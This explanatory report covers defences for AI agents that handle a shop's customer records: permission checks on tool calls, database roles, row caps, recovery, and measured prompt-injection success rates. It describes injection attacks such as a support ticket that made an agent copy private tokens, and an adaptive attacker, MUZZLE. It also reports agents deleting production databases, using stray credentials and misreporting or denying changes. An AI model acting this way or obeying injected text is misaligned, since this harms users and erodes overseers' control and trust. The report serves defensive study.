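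Ma and colleagues also tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo with 60 open-ended tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Its data includes third-party instructions that are useful to follow. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with either Qwen3-235B or MiniMax-M2.7, while an undefended agent completed 58% and 47% respectively, even during attacks.

Their own system, MetaPermit, which they published in September 2026, tries to keep the fixed rules but let a model judge the context. Before each tool call, a model answers five multiple-choice questions:

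| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action or only a conversation? | Action, conversation |
| Is the user's goal clear? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
| Could the action do irreversible harm or disclose private data? | High risk, low risk |
| Does this tool serve the user's goal? | Directly, as a prerequisite, as support, not at all |
| Does the user's request justify these arguments? | Yes, no |

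MetaPermit decides on each call by applying a short list of fixed rules to the answers. One rule refuses any call whose arguments the request doesn't justify. MetaPermit also refuses the call if the answers are incomplete or match no rule. The same rules apply to every task, so nobody has to write separate policies for updating addresses or paying bills.

In the researchers' example, Alice asks her agent to refund an overpayment to Bob. The list of transactions includes a note from Eve, an attacker, telling the agent to pay her instead. Alice's request justifies using the tool for sending money, but not sending the money to Eve. MetaPermit refuses the payment to Eve and sends the agent the reason, and the agent then pays Bob.

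With MetaPermit, agents completed 71% of AgentDojo tasks using Qwen3-235B and 69% using MiniMax-M2.7, close to or above the rates for undefended agents. Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, AgentDojo's checker counted no successful attacks with Qwen3-235B and six in 7,545 cases with MiniMax-M2.7. In all six, Ma and colleagues found the attacker's text only in the model's reasoning, where the model had rejected it.

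MetaPermit did better than CaMeL on the open-ended tasks, but it completed only 14% of them with Qwen3-235B and 28% with MiniMax-M2.7. Most of the time, it protected the user by interfering with a task that the undefended agent could often finish.

MetaPermit can also decide the same query differently from run to run, even though its rules are fixed. When given 50 authorization queries 20 times each, it made the same decision every time for only 42% of them. A model that answered "allow" or "deny" directly was this consistent for 32%. The same answers to the five questions always lead to the same decision, but the model's answers vary, and the rules can't check whether they are correct.

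In a harsher test, the researchers gave MetaPermit 95 malicious calls and an injection that revealed the questions and the answers needed for approval. The injection made the model underrate the risk of about one call in six, but MetaPermit refused all 95. These calls were plainly unrelated to the user's request. A false address for customer 4817 would be harder to catch, because the clerk did ask for addresses to be changed and the request doesn't contain any of the new ones. The model would have to decide whether the address was justified from the e-mails, which the attacker can put text in.

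Ma and colleagues find that MetaPermit's explanations help the agent complete tasks. But Guerin and Guerin (2026) argue in *KAIJU* that a hijacked agent can use refusals to explore the limits of a policy, and their own system hides refusals from the model. This risk is greatest when a model makes part of the decision. If the shop's policy allows mail only to people the clerk named, even a full explanation gives the attacker nothing useful.

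### Writing and changing the rules

Checking tool calls one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several calls. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier rule systems for this and proposes one that tracks data between tools and between agents. With this system, someone must still label each tool and write the rules.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for rules that depend on earlier tool calls. In the main example, an agent has to remove the private fields from a report, look up Alice's address in a company directory and send her the result once. Agenra checks that the text contains only public data and came from the tool that removes private fields. It also checks that the recipient came from the directory and that the agent hasn't already tried to send a message. A failed attempt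 counts, because the sender may not know whether the message arrived.

The shop could use similar rules to require that a new address come from the address extraction tool and to allow only one change per customer. But if the directory or the extraction tool returns wrong data, Agenra will still enforce the rules using that data.

Agenra, first published in August 2026, also deals with the problem that widening a permission can block a legitimate task and allow a forbidden one. Suppose an agent may delete file A once and file B once, and the code checks its permissions in order, starting with the one for B. An administrator then widens that permission to cover either file, still only once. When the agent deletes A, the code uses up the widened permission, so the agent can no longer delete B. But it can delete A a second time, using the permission originally meant for A.

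Before a policy revision takes effect, Agenra can check whether every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed will still work. Shivakumar and colleagues tested this on 51 revisions they wrote themselves. Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. Agenra's core is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about the code. The Python code that translates the policy and runs the tools has no such proof.

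A policy can pass this certification and still be unsafe. When the researchers raised the limit on sending the report from one to two, Agenra certified the change because all the old sequences still worked. But the new limit also let the agent send a second message, which the original task forbade.

They also tested Agenra with live agents under attack. Without a guard, an agent using a Qwen model sent the private report in 15 of 20 runs, and one using a Hermes model sent it in 1 of 20. Agenra reduced both to zero, but so did a simple check the researchers wrote by hand for this task. The attacks disrupted the agents' work with or without a guard, and only 5 of 20 Qwen runs and 10 of 20 Hermes runs delivered the right report. In separate trials with Claude models on software projects, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those trials couldn't show a benefit.

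The trials also showed that the policy was missing a rule. It required outgoing text to be public but did not require it to come from the tool that removes private fields. Five of the calls the agents proposed would have sent Alice some other public text. When the researchers replayed these calls, Agenra allowed them, but the handwritten check refused them. After the researchers added the missing rule, the agent could still satisfy it by running an attacker's record through the same tool, and blocking that required another rule.

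The shop's policy had a similar hole when it let the agent cite message 31 but enter a different street. Proofs about the enforcement code don't reveal such holes, because the code does exactly what the policy requires. Shivakumar and colleagues haven't studied how easily developers write policies in their language. An administrator could probably review every rule for a shop with four tools in an afternoon, but would have to repeat the review whenever the mail service or the database company changed what a tool does.

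## Protecting a database the agent can change

A policy on tool calls protects the customer records only from writes that pass through it. The database can also set its own limits, which apply whichever program sends the command. The shop can configure most of these limits if the hosting company gives it an administrator account for an ordinary database such as PostgreSQL. If the company instead sells a finished application for customer records, the shop can use only the permissions that the application offers.

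### Who may write, and to which records

The safest default is a read-only connection. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a system that turns questions into SQL, the command language of most databases. The system switches each PostgreSQL connection to read-only mode as soon as it opens, so the database rejects a command to change or delete rows even if the model generates one. But an agent that can send any SQL may be able to switch the mode off, so it is safer to use an account without write permission.

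Databases call such accounts roles. The clerk's agent could look up customers through a read-only role and change addresses through another one, which an administrator could set up in PostgreSQL like this:

```
GRANT SELECT (id, name, email, delivery_address)
    ON customers TO support_agent;
GRANT UPDATE (delivery_address)
    ON customers TO support_agent;
```

This role can't read payment details or delete a record. It also can't change the e-mail address on a record, which matters because the shop's policy compares that address with the sender's.

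*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested how much limited roles help. The study ran 9,468 trials with six small models, using an imaginary shop built on nine database systems. In one task, the agent had to summarise support notes, one of which contained an injected instruction.

The roles that vendors recommend stopped agents from dropping whole tables, but most still let agents delete rows. On PostgreSQL, MySQL and two other systems, agents destroyed original rows almost as often with the limited role as without it. Between a third and a little over half of those losses came from agents following the injected instruction to delete rows. Kaya and colleagues added this analysis after seeing their first results, and larger models might behave differently. Still, the clerk's task never requires deleting a row, so the role should omit that permission.

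A limited role also fails if the agent finds a credential with more permissions. The researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the tables. Agents used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password.

Column permissions apply to every customer's record, but row-level rules can limit which records a role can reach by adding a condition to each query. The shop's own code could keep a list of customers who have asked for a change, and the database could let the agent's role see and update only those customers' records. A hijacked agent that tried to read every customer's record would get only the records of customers on the list.

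The shop can also stop the agent from writing SQL at all. An administrator stores a small program in the database, which takes a customer number and a new address as input. The administrator then gives the agent's role permission to run that program but not to update the table directly. The program can enforce the shop's rules on every change.

*When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) gives a reason to put such rules in the database. Agents often write SQL for a single task and then discard it, so there is no lasting application code to hold the rules. The researchers inspected SQL that models had generated and found several statements with unfilled placeholders and no warning. A database that requires a valid postcode would reject "[NEW ADDRESS]", whichever program sent it. When told about the rules, the models wrote more checks, but their SQL was also longer and more varied, and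 it had to handle simultaneous writes correctly each time.

### 214 addresses and a faulty condition

Suppose a business customer e-mails a spreadsheet of new delivery addresses for 214 of its branches, each with its own record in the database. Changing them one at a time would be slow, so the shop lets the agent load the spreadsheet into a table called `moves` and write one SQL statement. The agent writes this:

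```
UPDATE customers
SET delivery_address = moves.new_address
FROM moves
WHERE customers.country = moves.country;
```

The last line should compare customer numbers. It compares countries instead, so it matches all 40,000 customers in the country and would give each of them some branch's address.

*Soteria* (2026), a system that checks an agent's plans against fixed rules, includes a rule that every update must contain a WHERE clause, the part of the statement that selects rows. That rule catches an update without the clause, but it does not catch this statement, which has one.

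The shop can prevent this mistake by capping the number of rows a statement can change. It can enforce the cap with a trigger, which is code that the database runs whenever a table changes. The trigger counts the changed rows and raises an error because 40,000 exceeds the limit of 250. The database then cancels the whole statement and leaves every address as it was.

The cap has to cover the whole task, because an agent that receives an error may split the job, and 160 statements of 250 rows each would change all 40,000 records. A minimum is useful too, because an update that matches no rows usually finishes without an error. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* notes that the calling program has to check the row count to detect this. In this case the shop knows the right number, so the trigger could require exactly 214 rows.

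Row-level rules can make the same mistake harder to see. If the role may change only the records of the 214 branches, the faulty statement changes only those records. The number of changed rows would then be correct, even though many branches would have another branch's address.

A preview shows such errors before they take effect. The database runs the update inside a transaction, a group of changes that it saves or discards together. The shop's software lists the old and new address for each record, and code compares each new address with the spreadsheet row for the same customer number. The clerk needs to read only the mismatches. If the clerk approves, the database commits the transaction, which makes the changes permanent. Otherwise it rolls the transaction back.

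The database normally locks the affected records until the transaction ends, so the transaction shouldn't stay open while waiting for a person's approval. The software can instead save the proposed changes in a separate table and apply them in a short transaction after approval.

These controls don't stop a change to an address that is plausible but wrong. Suppose customer 4817 has asked for a change this week, and the attacker's e-mail misleads the agent into putting his address on her record. The agent's database role may edit the address column, and the row-level rule includes her row. The stored program accepts the address because it is real, and one changed row is far below any cap. The preview shows an old address and a new one, as it does for every other customer. The transaction commits, and her next parcel goes to the attacker.

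The customer is the person most likely to notice a wrong address, so the shop can text her whenever her address changes and hold parcels for a day afterwards. The phone number must come from a column that the agent can't edit.

### Recovery from a copy or a log

If nobody notices the mistake before the commit, the shop needs an earlier version of the data. It can recover one from a full copy, made perhaps every night, and a log of every change since. An administrator restores the copy on a separate server and replays the log up to just before the mistake.

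Kaya and colleagues tested recovery from 22 kinds of scripted mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting too many rows. With the vendors' minimum backup set-up, they recovered every protected row on all four relational databases they tried. On MySQL and MariaDB, however, an administrator account created by a scripted mistake remained after the restore, so the shop should check its database accounts as well as its records.

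When no backups or other safeguards had been set up in advance, recovery depended on the database's defaults. Apache Cassandra automatically saves a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and agents caused no permanent loss of protected rows there in 432 trials. On MySQL and SQLite, they caused permanent loss in 15% of trials. That rate overstates the harm to original data, because in more than half of all the trials with a loss, agents had destroyed only a spare copy of the orders table. The researchers had also cleared the MySQL log that might have helped with recovery.

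A history table is a better way to correct one wrong address than restoring the whole database to an earlier moment, which also discards the good changes made since. Each time an address changes, a trigger saves the old value, the time and the role responsible, so staff can put back a single record. The agent's role must have no permission to edit or delete that history.

The shop shouldn't rely on the agent to report the damage. Kaya and colleagues found no usable report from the agent in at least a fifth of the damaging trials, usually because it reached its turn limit before writing one. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, agents omitted or denied the change.

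### E-mails and payments that a rollback leaves in place

A transaction can undo a change because the database controls both the old and the new value until the commit. The database doesn't control other companies' services. If the agent changes a customer's address, refunds a delivery fee and e-mails the customer during the transaction, a rollback restores the old address but doesn't reverse the refund or recall the e-mail.

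The shop can avoid part of the problem by sending messages last. The agent saves each confirmation e-mail in a table, in the same transaction as the address change, and a separate program sends it only after the commit. If the cap cancels the faulty update, it also cancels the saved e-mails, so none of the 40,000 customers receives one.

Developers can write compensating actions for effects that have already happened. *Agent libOS* (2026) traces these to sagas, a method for long transactions in which each step has a matching action to offset it. The shop could reverse a mistaken refund with a new charge, send a correction after a wrong e-mail, or ask the courier to redirect a parcel. Each of these new actions can fail, and a correction can't undo the disclosure of the customer list to a stranger. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state between tasks, found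 a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

Repeated requests are another danger. Suppose the agent asks a payment service for a refund and the connection times out. The service may have made the refund even though its reply never arrived, or it may never have received the request. The customer may get the money twice if the agent tries again, or nothing if it gives up.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in 25,930 trials on simulated services for billing, mail and other work. When a reply was lost, the best models checked whether the action had happened before trying again. They duplicated it in 0.5% of trials, compared with 18% for weaker models.

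Checking whether an action went through before retrying it doesn't help when the original request is still on its way. The agent finds no refund and sends another request, and then both arrive. The same leading models duplicated the action in 56% of these trials. Li proves that no method based only on checking can prevent these duplicates unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. When the network itself delivered one request twice, the models produced duplicates in 74% of trials.

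The remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request and repeats on every retry. The service carries out the request for each key at most once and returns the original result for any repeat. When Li made every simulated service accept keys, agents used them in 98% of trials, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining duplicate, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying.

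Ordinary code can attach the key more reliably than a model can. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents and the time period. But a retry would get a new key if it fell in the next period or if the model reworded the e-mail. The shop could instead base the key on the job, such as "refund for message 31", so that every retry has the same key.

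Some actions need no key. For example, setting customer 4817's address to 12 Mill Lane twice has the same result as doing it once, provided nobody has changed it in between. Duplicate emails are harder to prevent because many mail services accept no key. Compensating for a duplicate afterwards doesn't fully undo it either. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged. In 90% of the trials with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

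### Permission that lapses before the write

Suppose the clerk approves the 214 changes, but the business customer then reports that the spreadsheet was wrong, and a colleague withdraws the approval. An agent that has already read the approval may still send the update. If the database checks whether anyone has edited the records since the preview, the update will pass that check because the records haven't changed.

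*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization to close this gap. The service that saves the change checks the permission in the same indivisible step as the write. The approval must still be in force and cover exactly this change. The facts behind it must still hold, any earlier steps it depends on must have finished, and the task must not have been cancelled.

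The same approval has to meet all of these conditions. Suppose a clerk approves a change to version 7 of a record, and a colleague then edits the record, making it version 8. Someone approves the change again for version 8 but later withdraws that approval. A program that checks each condition separately could find that the first approval is still in force and that the second is for the current version. It would then save the change, even though no approval for version 8 is in force.

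In the shop, the stored program for changing an address could work like this:

```
change_address(customer, new_address, approval)
    begin transaction
    lock the approval
        stop unless it is in force and names this customer and address
    lock the customer's record
        stop unless it is the version the clerk saw
    save the old address in the history table
    write the new address
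    commit
```

This works if the approvals are in the same database as the customers. If another service stores the approvals, Santos-Grueiro has it issue a reservation that permits one exact change, works once and soon expires. The database uses up the reservation as it saves the change. If the clerk withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the change can still go through until the reservation expires.

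As evidence that real products have this problem, the paper cites 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. All the flaws have since been fixed. In 12 of the advisories, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running an approved command with different arguments. In the other five, an approval remained valid after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting the approved script. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so the advisories don't show how common the problem is in other products.

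Santos-Grueiro also gave five models 18 tasks in which something relevant changed partway through, such as the withdrawal of an approval. The models had instructions to act only while the permission and its conditions still held. Depending on the run, the agent got no signal of the change, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows the number of runs in which an agent without commit-time checks completed the task with an unauthorized change.

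| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. A notice worked well for the three strongest models. With the status tool, GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while the other four models each did so in fewer than half of their runs. Even a perfectly attentive agent can't react if someone withdraws an approval after the agent's last check.

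Another test used three customer-service tasks, including an address change. When the approval disappeared just before the first write, four of the five models made the forbidden change in all three runs. The benchmark's scorer gave them full marks because it compares only the final contents of the database.

The commit-time check blocked every unauthorized change in these tests. The test design partly guaranteed this result, since the service and the scoring applied the same rule. The check can't enforce a condition that the policy leaves out, and it can refuse harmless changes. With LangChain, all five models proposed two approved edits to the same record at the same time. The first edit created a new version of the record, so the check refused the second and the agent needed a fresh approval. The shop could reduce such refusals by tying an approval to the old address instead of the whole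 record. The paper's selection software added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds, so speed is not an obstacle.

### Deletions without an attacker

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change. The agent deleted the application's production database, the live one its users depend on, and told him a rollback wouldn't work. He recovered the data anyway, Fortune (2025) reported.

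The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and the agent still had permission to change the live data. The missing safeguard was a separate development database, with the production credentials kept out of the agent's reach. SFist (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". Replit began to separate the two databases automatically, improved its rollback and added a planning-only mode for the agent. Its changelog for October 2025 lists a seven-day period in which support staff can restore a deleted database.

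In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. It is the best-documented case of the year, with published accounts from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and from Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a test environment. According to Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, it ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found a Railway token in an unrelated file and used it to send one request, which deleted the volume that held the production database.

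The agent deleted the storage underneath the database, so a limited database role, a row cap or a transaction would have made no difference. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete volumes. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API carried them out immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee confirmed in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that API deletions had no grace period.

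Crane also lost access to the backups that Railway kept with the volume, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. His customers rebuilt their bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. Some of his newest customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Restoring one company's database doesn't make it match other companies' records.

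Railway later recovered all the data. In the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. PocketOS lacked two safeguards, a delay before permanent deletion and a recent backup of its own that the token couldn't affect. Railway now delays deletions through the API by 48 hours and also delays the deletion of backups.

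Kaya and colleagues describe a similar case from February 2026, in which an agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club and its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff restored the database from a snapshot held internally. In all three cases, the data survived in a place the agent couldn't reach. However, a delay on deleting volumes wouldn't help recover 40,000 overwritten addresses, because overwriting them doesn't delete the database or its storage.

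### A support ticket that discloses private tables

An agent with a privileged role can do harm even when no data is lost. In 2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack on a test database hosted on Supabase, a PostgreSQL hosting service. The database stored support tickets and, in a private table, access tokens for other services.

Customers could create and read only their own tickets. Support staff could read and answer tickets but couldn't open the private table. But a developer's agent connected through Supabase's MCP server with a role called `service_role`, which ignores all row-level rules (Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*).

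An attacker submitted a ticket containing instructions for the agent. When a developer asked to see the latest tickets, the agent read a private table and copied tokens from it into the attacker's ticket. The agent had no network connection to the attacker, but it didn't need one because the attacker could read the ticket. The security company Pomerium points out that every command was within the agent's permissions.

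The missing safeguard was a role that obeys row-level rules and has no access to the private table. Read-only mode would also have stopped this version of the attack, because it required the agent to write to the ticket. But that mode wouldn't have stopped the agent from reading the tokens and sending them out through another tool.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) states that no customer has reported a leak of this kind and that its MCP server doesn't bypass row-level security. It also concedes that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did in the demonstration, and row-level rules don't restrict a role that is exempt from them. Supabase had added warnings to query results, telling the model not to follow instructions contained in the results, and had experimented with classifiers. It found that these measures reduced the risk but didn't remove it.

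Supabase offers a read-only mode and lets users limit which project an agent can query and which tools it gets. Its main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data. A developer can usually follow this by using a test copy, but the clerk's agent has to change real addresses. The shop could still keep the agent out of the live database by giving it a separate table with only the names and addresses of this week's customers. A short program that doesn't use a model would then copy approved addresses into the real records.

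## How often attackers hijack agents in tests

The instructions hidden in the clerk's mailbox do harm only if the agent follows them. In researchers' tests, agents followed such instructions anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted and how hard the attackers tried.

### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers define "success" and "attempt" differently. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about public contests run by the security company Gray Swan, Zou reports both a 100% success rate and one violation in every 25 chats (4%). Both can be true if the first figure is the share of agents that somebody eventually broke and the second is the share of chats with a violation.

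Depending on the test, an attack succeeds when the agent begins to pursue the attacker's goal, when it achieves the goal, or only when it achieves the goal and hides this from the user. Tests also differ in whether the attacker sends one fixed message or rewrites it after each failure, and in whether researchers test the model alone or with the product's safeguards on.

A low attack success rate can be a sign of a poor agent, because an agent that often fails to send e-mails for its user will often fail to send them for an attacker too. In one test reported in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), attacks against Nemotron 3 Ultra succeeded only 1.2% of the time, but the model completed just 61% of users' tasks when nobody was attacking.

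An agent with a 1% hijacking rate in one test may therefore be easier to hijack than an agent with a 5% rate in another. To rank agents fairly, testers need to use the same attacks, scenarios, number of attempts and safeguards for each one.

### A competition with 464 attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan ran the competition in collaboration with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. The 464 participants attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded.

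That is 3.2% of all attempts. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. Dividing by submissions instead would give a rate of 12.8%.

One scenario resembles the clerk's task. A user asks an agent to check for urgent e-mails, and an attacker who controls the text of a marketing message tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply concealed it. An attack had to pass both checks to succeed, so the user would have seen an ordinary-looking answer.

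Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. The relative difference is smaller when counted by scenario. Participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards these rates, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Newer models have replaced both.

Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents that call tools, 3.13% on agents that operate a screen, and 2.51% on coding agents. The researchers suspect that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they used records of real sessions, which may resemble what the models saw in safety training.

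The competition measured the models alone, so the organisers asked vendors to switch off filters that would normally check inputs and outputs. Participants could also read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. But the rates average over beginners and experts, so a skilled attacker might beat the average even with less information. The researchers also caution that participants spread their effort unevenly and that a successful attack didn't always work when repeated.

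The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with only small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who has an attack that works on a strong model therefore doesn't have to know which model the shop uses.

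### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test complete coding products. The company tested the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available on 17 July 2026, using 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. It ran each scenario ten times. The attackers' goals included stealing data, committing fraud and phishing for credentials.

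None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's comparable Auto-review mode, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded.

Zero successes don't prove that the true rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

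(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 720, the limit is about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario aren't independent, because a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. Counting each of the 72 scenarios only once gives a limit of about 4%. The right limit is probably between the two.

The same problem affects the result for Codex. Its 42 successes could all come from five scenarios, in which case a different set of 72 scenarios might have given a noticeably different rate.

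When Trajectory Labs ran the agents without these checks, attacks succeeded against the Claude models in an average of 0.09% of attempts, or about two in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. Because the models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, the test could hardly measure what it adds. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate without checks was 19.03%, so Auto-review prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

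Several features of the test limit the comparison between the two companies:

- Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, not against any of the models in the results.
- It used its own browser connection for both products, so it didn't test the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions.
- GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at a setting called high.
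- OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

The attacks were developed on one Claude model, and it isn't obvious whether that favours Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparison. They might work better on other Claude models than on GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make the zero more impressive. But nobody adapted them to the newer Claude models or to auto mode, as a determined attacker would.

### Attackers who adapt

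Developers often test a defence on a published collection of attacks that other people wrote before the defence existed, and they can adjust the defence until those attacks fail. A real attacker can study the finished defence and keep rewording an attack based on the results of each attempt.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested defences with attacks that adapt in this way. According to Dziemian and colleagues, such attacks easily bypassed defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. A test with fixed attacks can therefore reveal a weak defence, but a good result shows mainly that the defence stops those attacks.

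In a recent example, Johann Rehberger developed an attack specifically for auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of zero, which comes from 72 scenarios that weren't designed to target auto mode.

*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) automates the adaptive attacker. It first watches a browser agent do a harmless task and ranks the places on each page where an outsider could put text that the agent will read. It also has the agent perform the malicious task directly to find the necessary steps. It then writes an instruction, tries it against the agent's model and rewords it until it looks promising. Next, it runs the whole task with the instruction on the page. If the attack fails, the system determines whether the agent ignored the text or never saw it, and changes the wording or the location.

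The researchers ran MUZZLE on imitation websites with 11 combinations of user task and attacker's goal, five times each. An agent using GPT-4o adopted the attacker's goal in 43 of the 55 runs but achieved it in only 18. The success rate is therefore 78% or 33%, depending on whether adopting the goal counts as success. GPT-4o often returned to the user's task partway through the attack, particularly when the attacker wanted it to delete something.

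MUZZLE found 44 attacks that achieved their goals, including those from runs with two other models and a second agent design. In one, which worked in two of five runs, a reply to a classified advertisement led the agent to open a separate database tool, sign in with stored credentials and delete a table of orders. Another presented a fake login page as a verification step, and the agent typed in the user's password in four of five runs. A token that can't delete tables would have limited the damage in the first case, as would a password manager that recognises the site's address in the second.

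Syros and colleagues also compared MUZZLE with a fixed attack template from earlier research. MUZZLE's attacks succeeded 86.7% of the time and the template's 20%, over ten runs on each of three websites. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of adapting the attack, because the researchers chose goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack. The models were also old and had no special protection against injections, so current products should resist attacks better.

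The Beam report includes both types of test for a single, newer model. Reflection AI first used a fixed message, written to look as if it came from the user, in tasks based on AgentDojo and its more open-ended extension. Without added protection, the attack succeeded against Beam in 3.1% of 949 cases on the AgentDojo tasks and 3.6% of 560 on the extension. When Reflection added a short policy to the developer's instructions telling the model to treat tool results as data, the rates fell to 0.3% and zero. For another model, Inkling 1T, the policy reduced the rate on the AgentDojo tasks from 43.4% to 1.1%.

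A few lines of text produced these large improvements, but Reflection points out that they apply to one fixed attack. Reflection also had Gray Swan test Beam with Shade, an automated attacker trained on techniques from Gray Swan's competitions. Shade made up to 200 attempts in each of 85 scenarios taken from recorded sessions with coding agents and personal assistants.

Gray Swan calculates both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Reflection reports that, in a group of tests that included prompt injection, single attempts rarely worked, but a persistent search could find a working attack in most scenarios. Gray Swan ran Beam in other scaffolding, so the results don't show whether Reflection's policy would have helped. The results are also a poor basis for ranking Beam against Claude, because Shade had trained against Claude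 models.

### What developers publish about their own models

Developers describe their safety tests in a system card, a document released with a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 appeared in July 2026. It includes a Gray Swan benchmark that reports how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these results:

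| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Not quoted | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not quoted | 20.0% |

Anthropic also found no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result applies to Anthropic's own software. By the calculation used above, if the scenarios are independent, attacks could still work in about 2% of similar ones.

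OpenAI updated its card for GPT-5.6 in August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user types the malicious instructions. An operator who looked only at the direct rate would greatly underestimate the danger from indirect attacks such as a hostile e-mail.

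GPT-5.6 Sol now has four published rates for indirect injection:

| Test | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own tests | 3.77% | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
| Trajectory Labs, Auto-review on | 5.83% | Share of attempts that got past the model and Codex's check |
| Trajectory Labs, full access | 19.03% | Share of the same attempts that succeeded without that check |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | 20.0% | Chance of at least one success within 15 attempts |

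The last two rates are nearly equal, but one is for a single attempt and the other is for fifteen. OpenAI's 3.77% also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 2.0% for Opus 5, because the first is a rate for single attacks and the second is for repeated ones.

Not every developer publishes figures like these. VentureBeat compared documents four developers had released by May 2026. Anthropic reported injection tests for tools, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card included a single score, for connectors to other services, tested with known attacks. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

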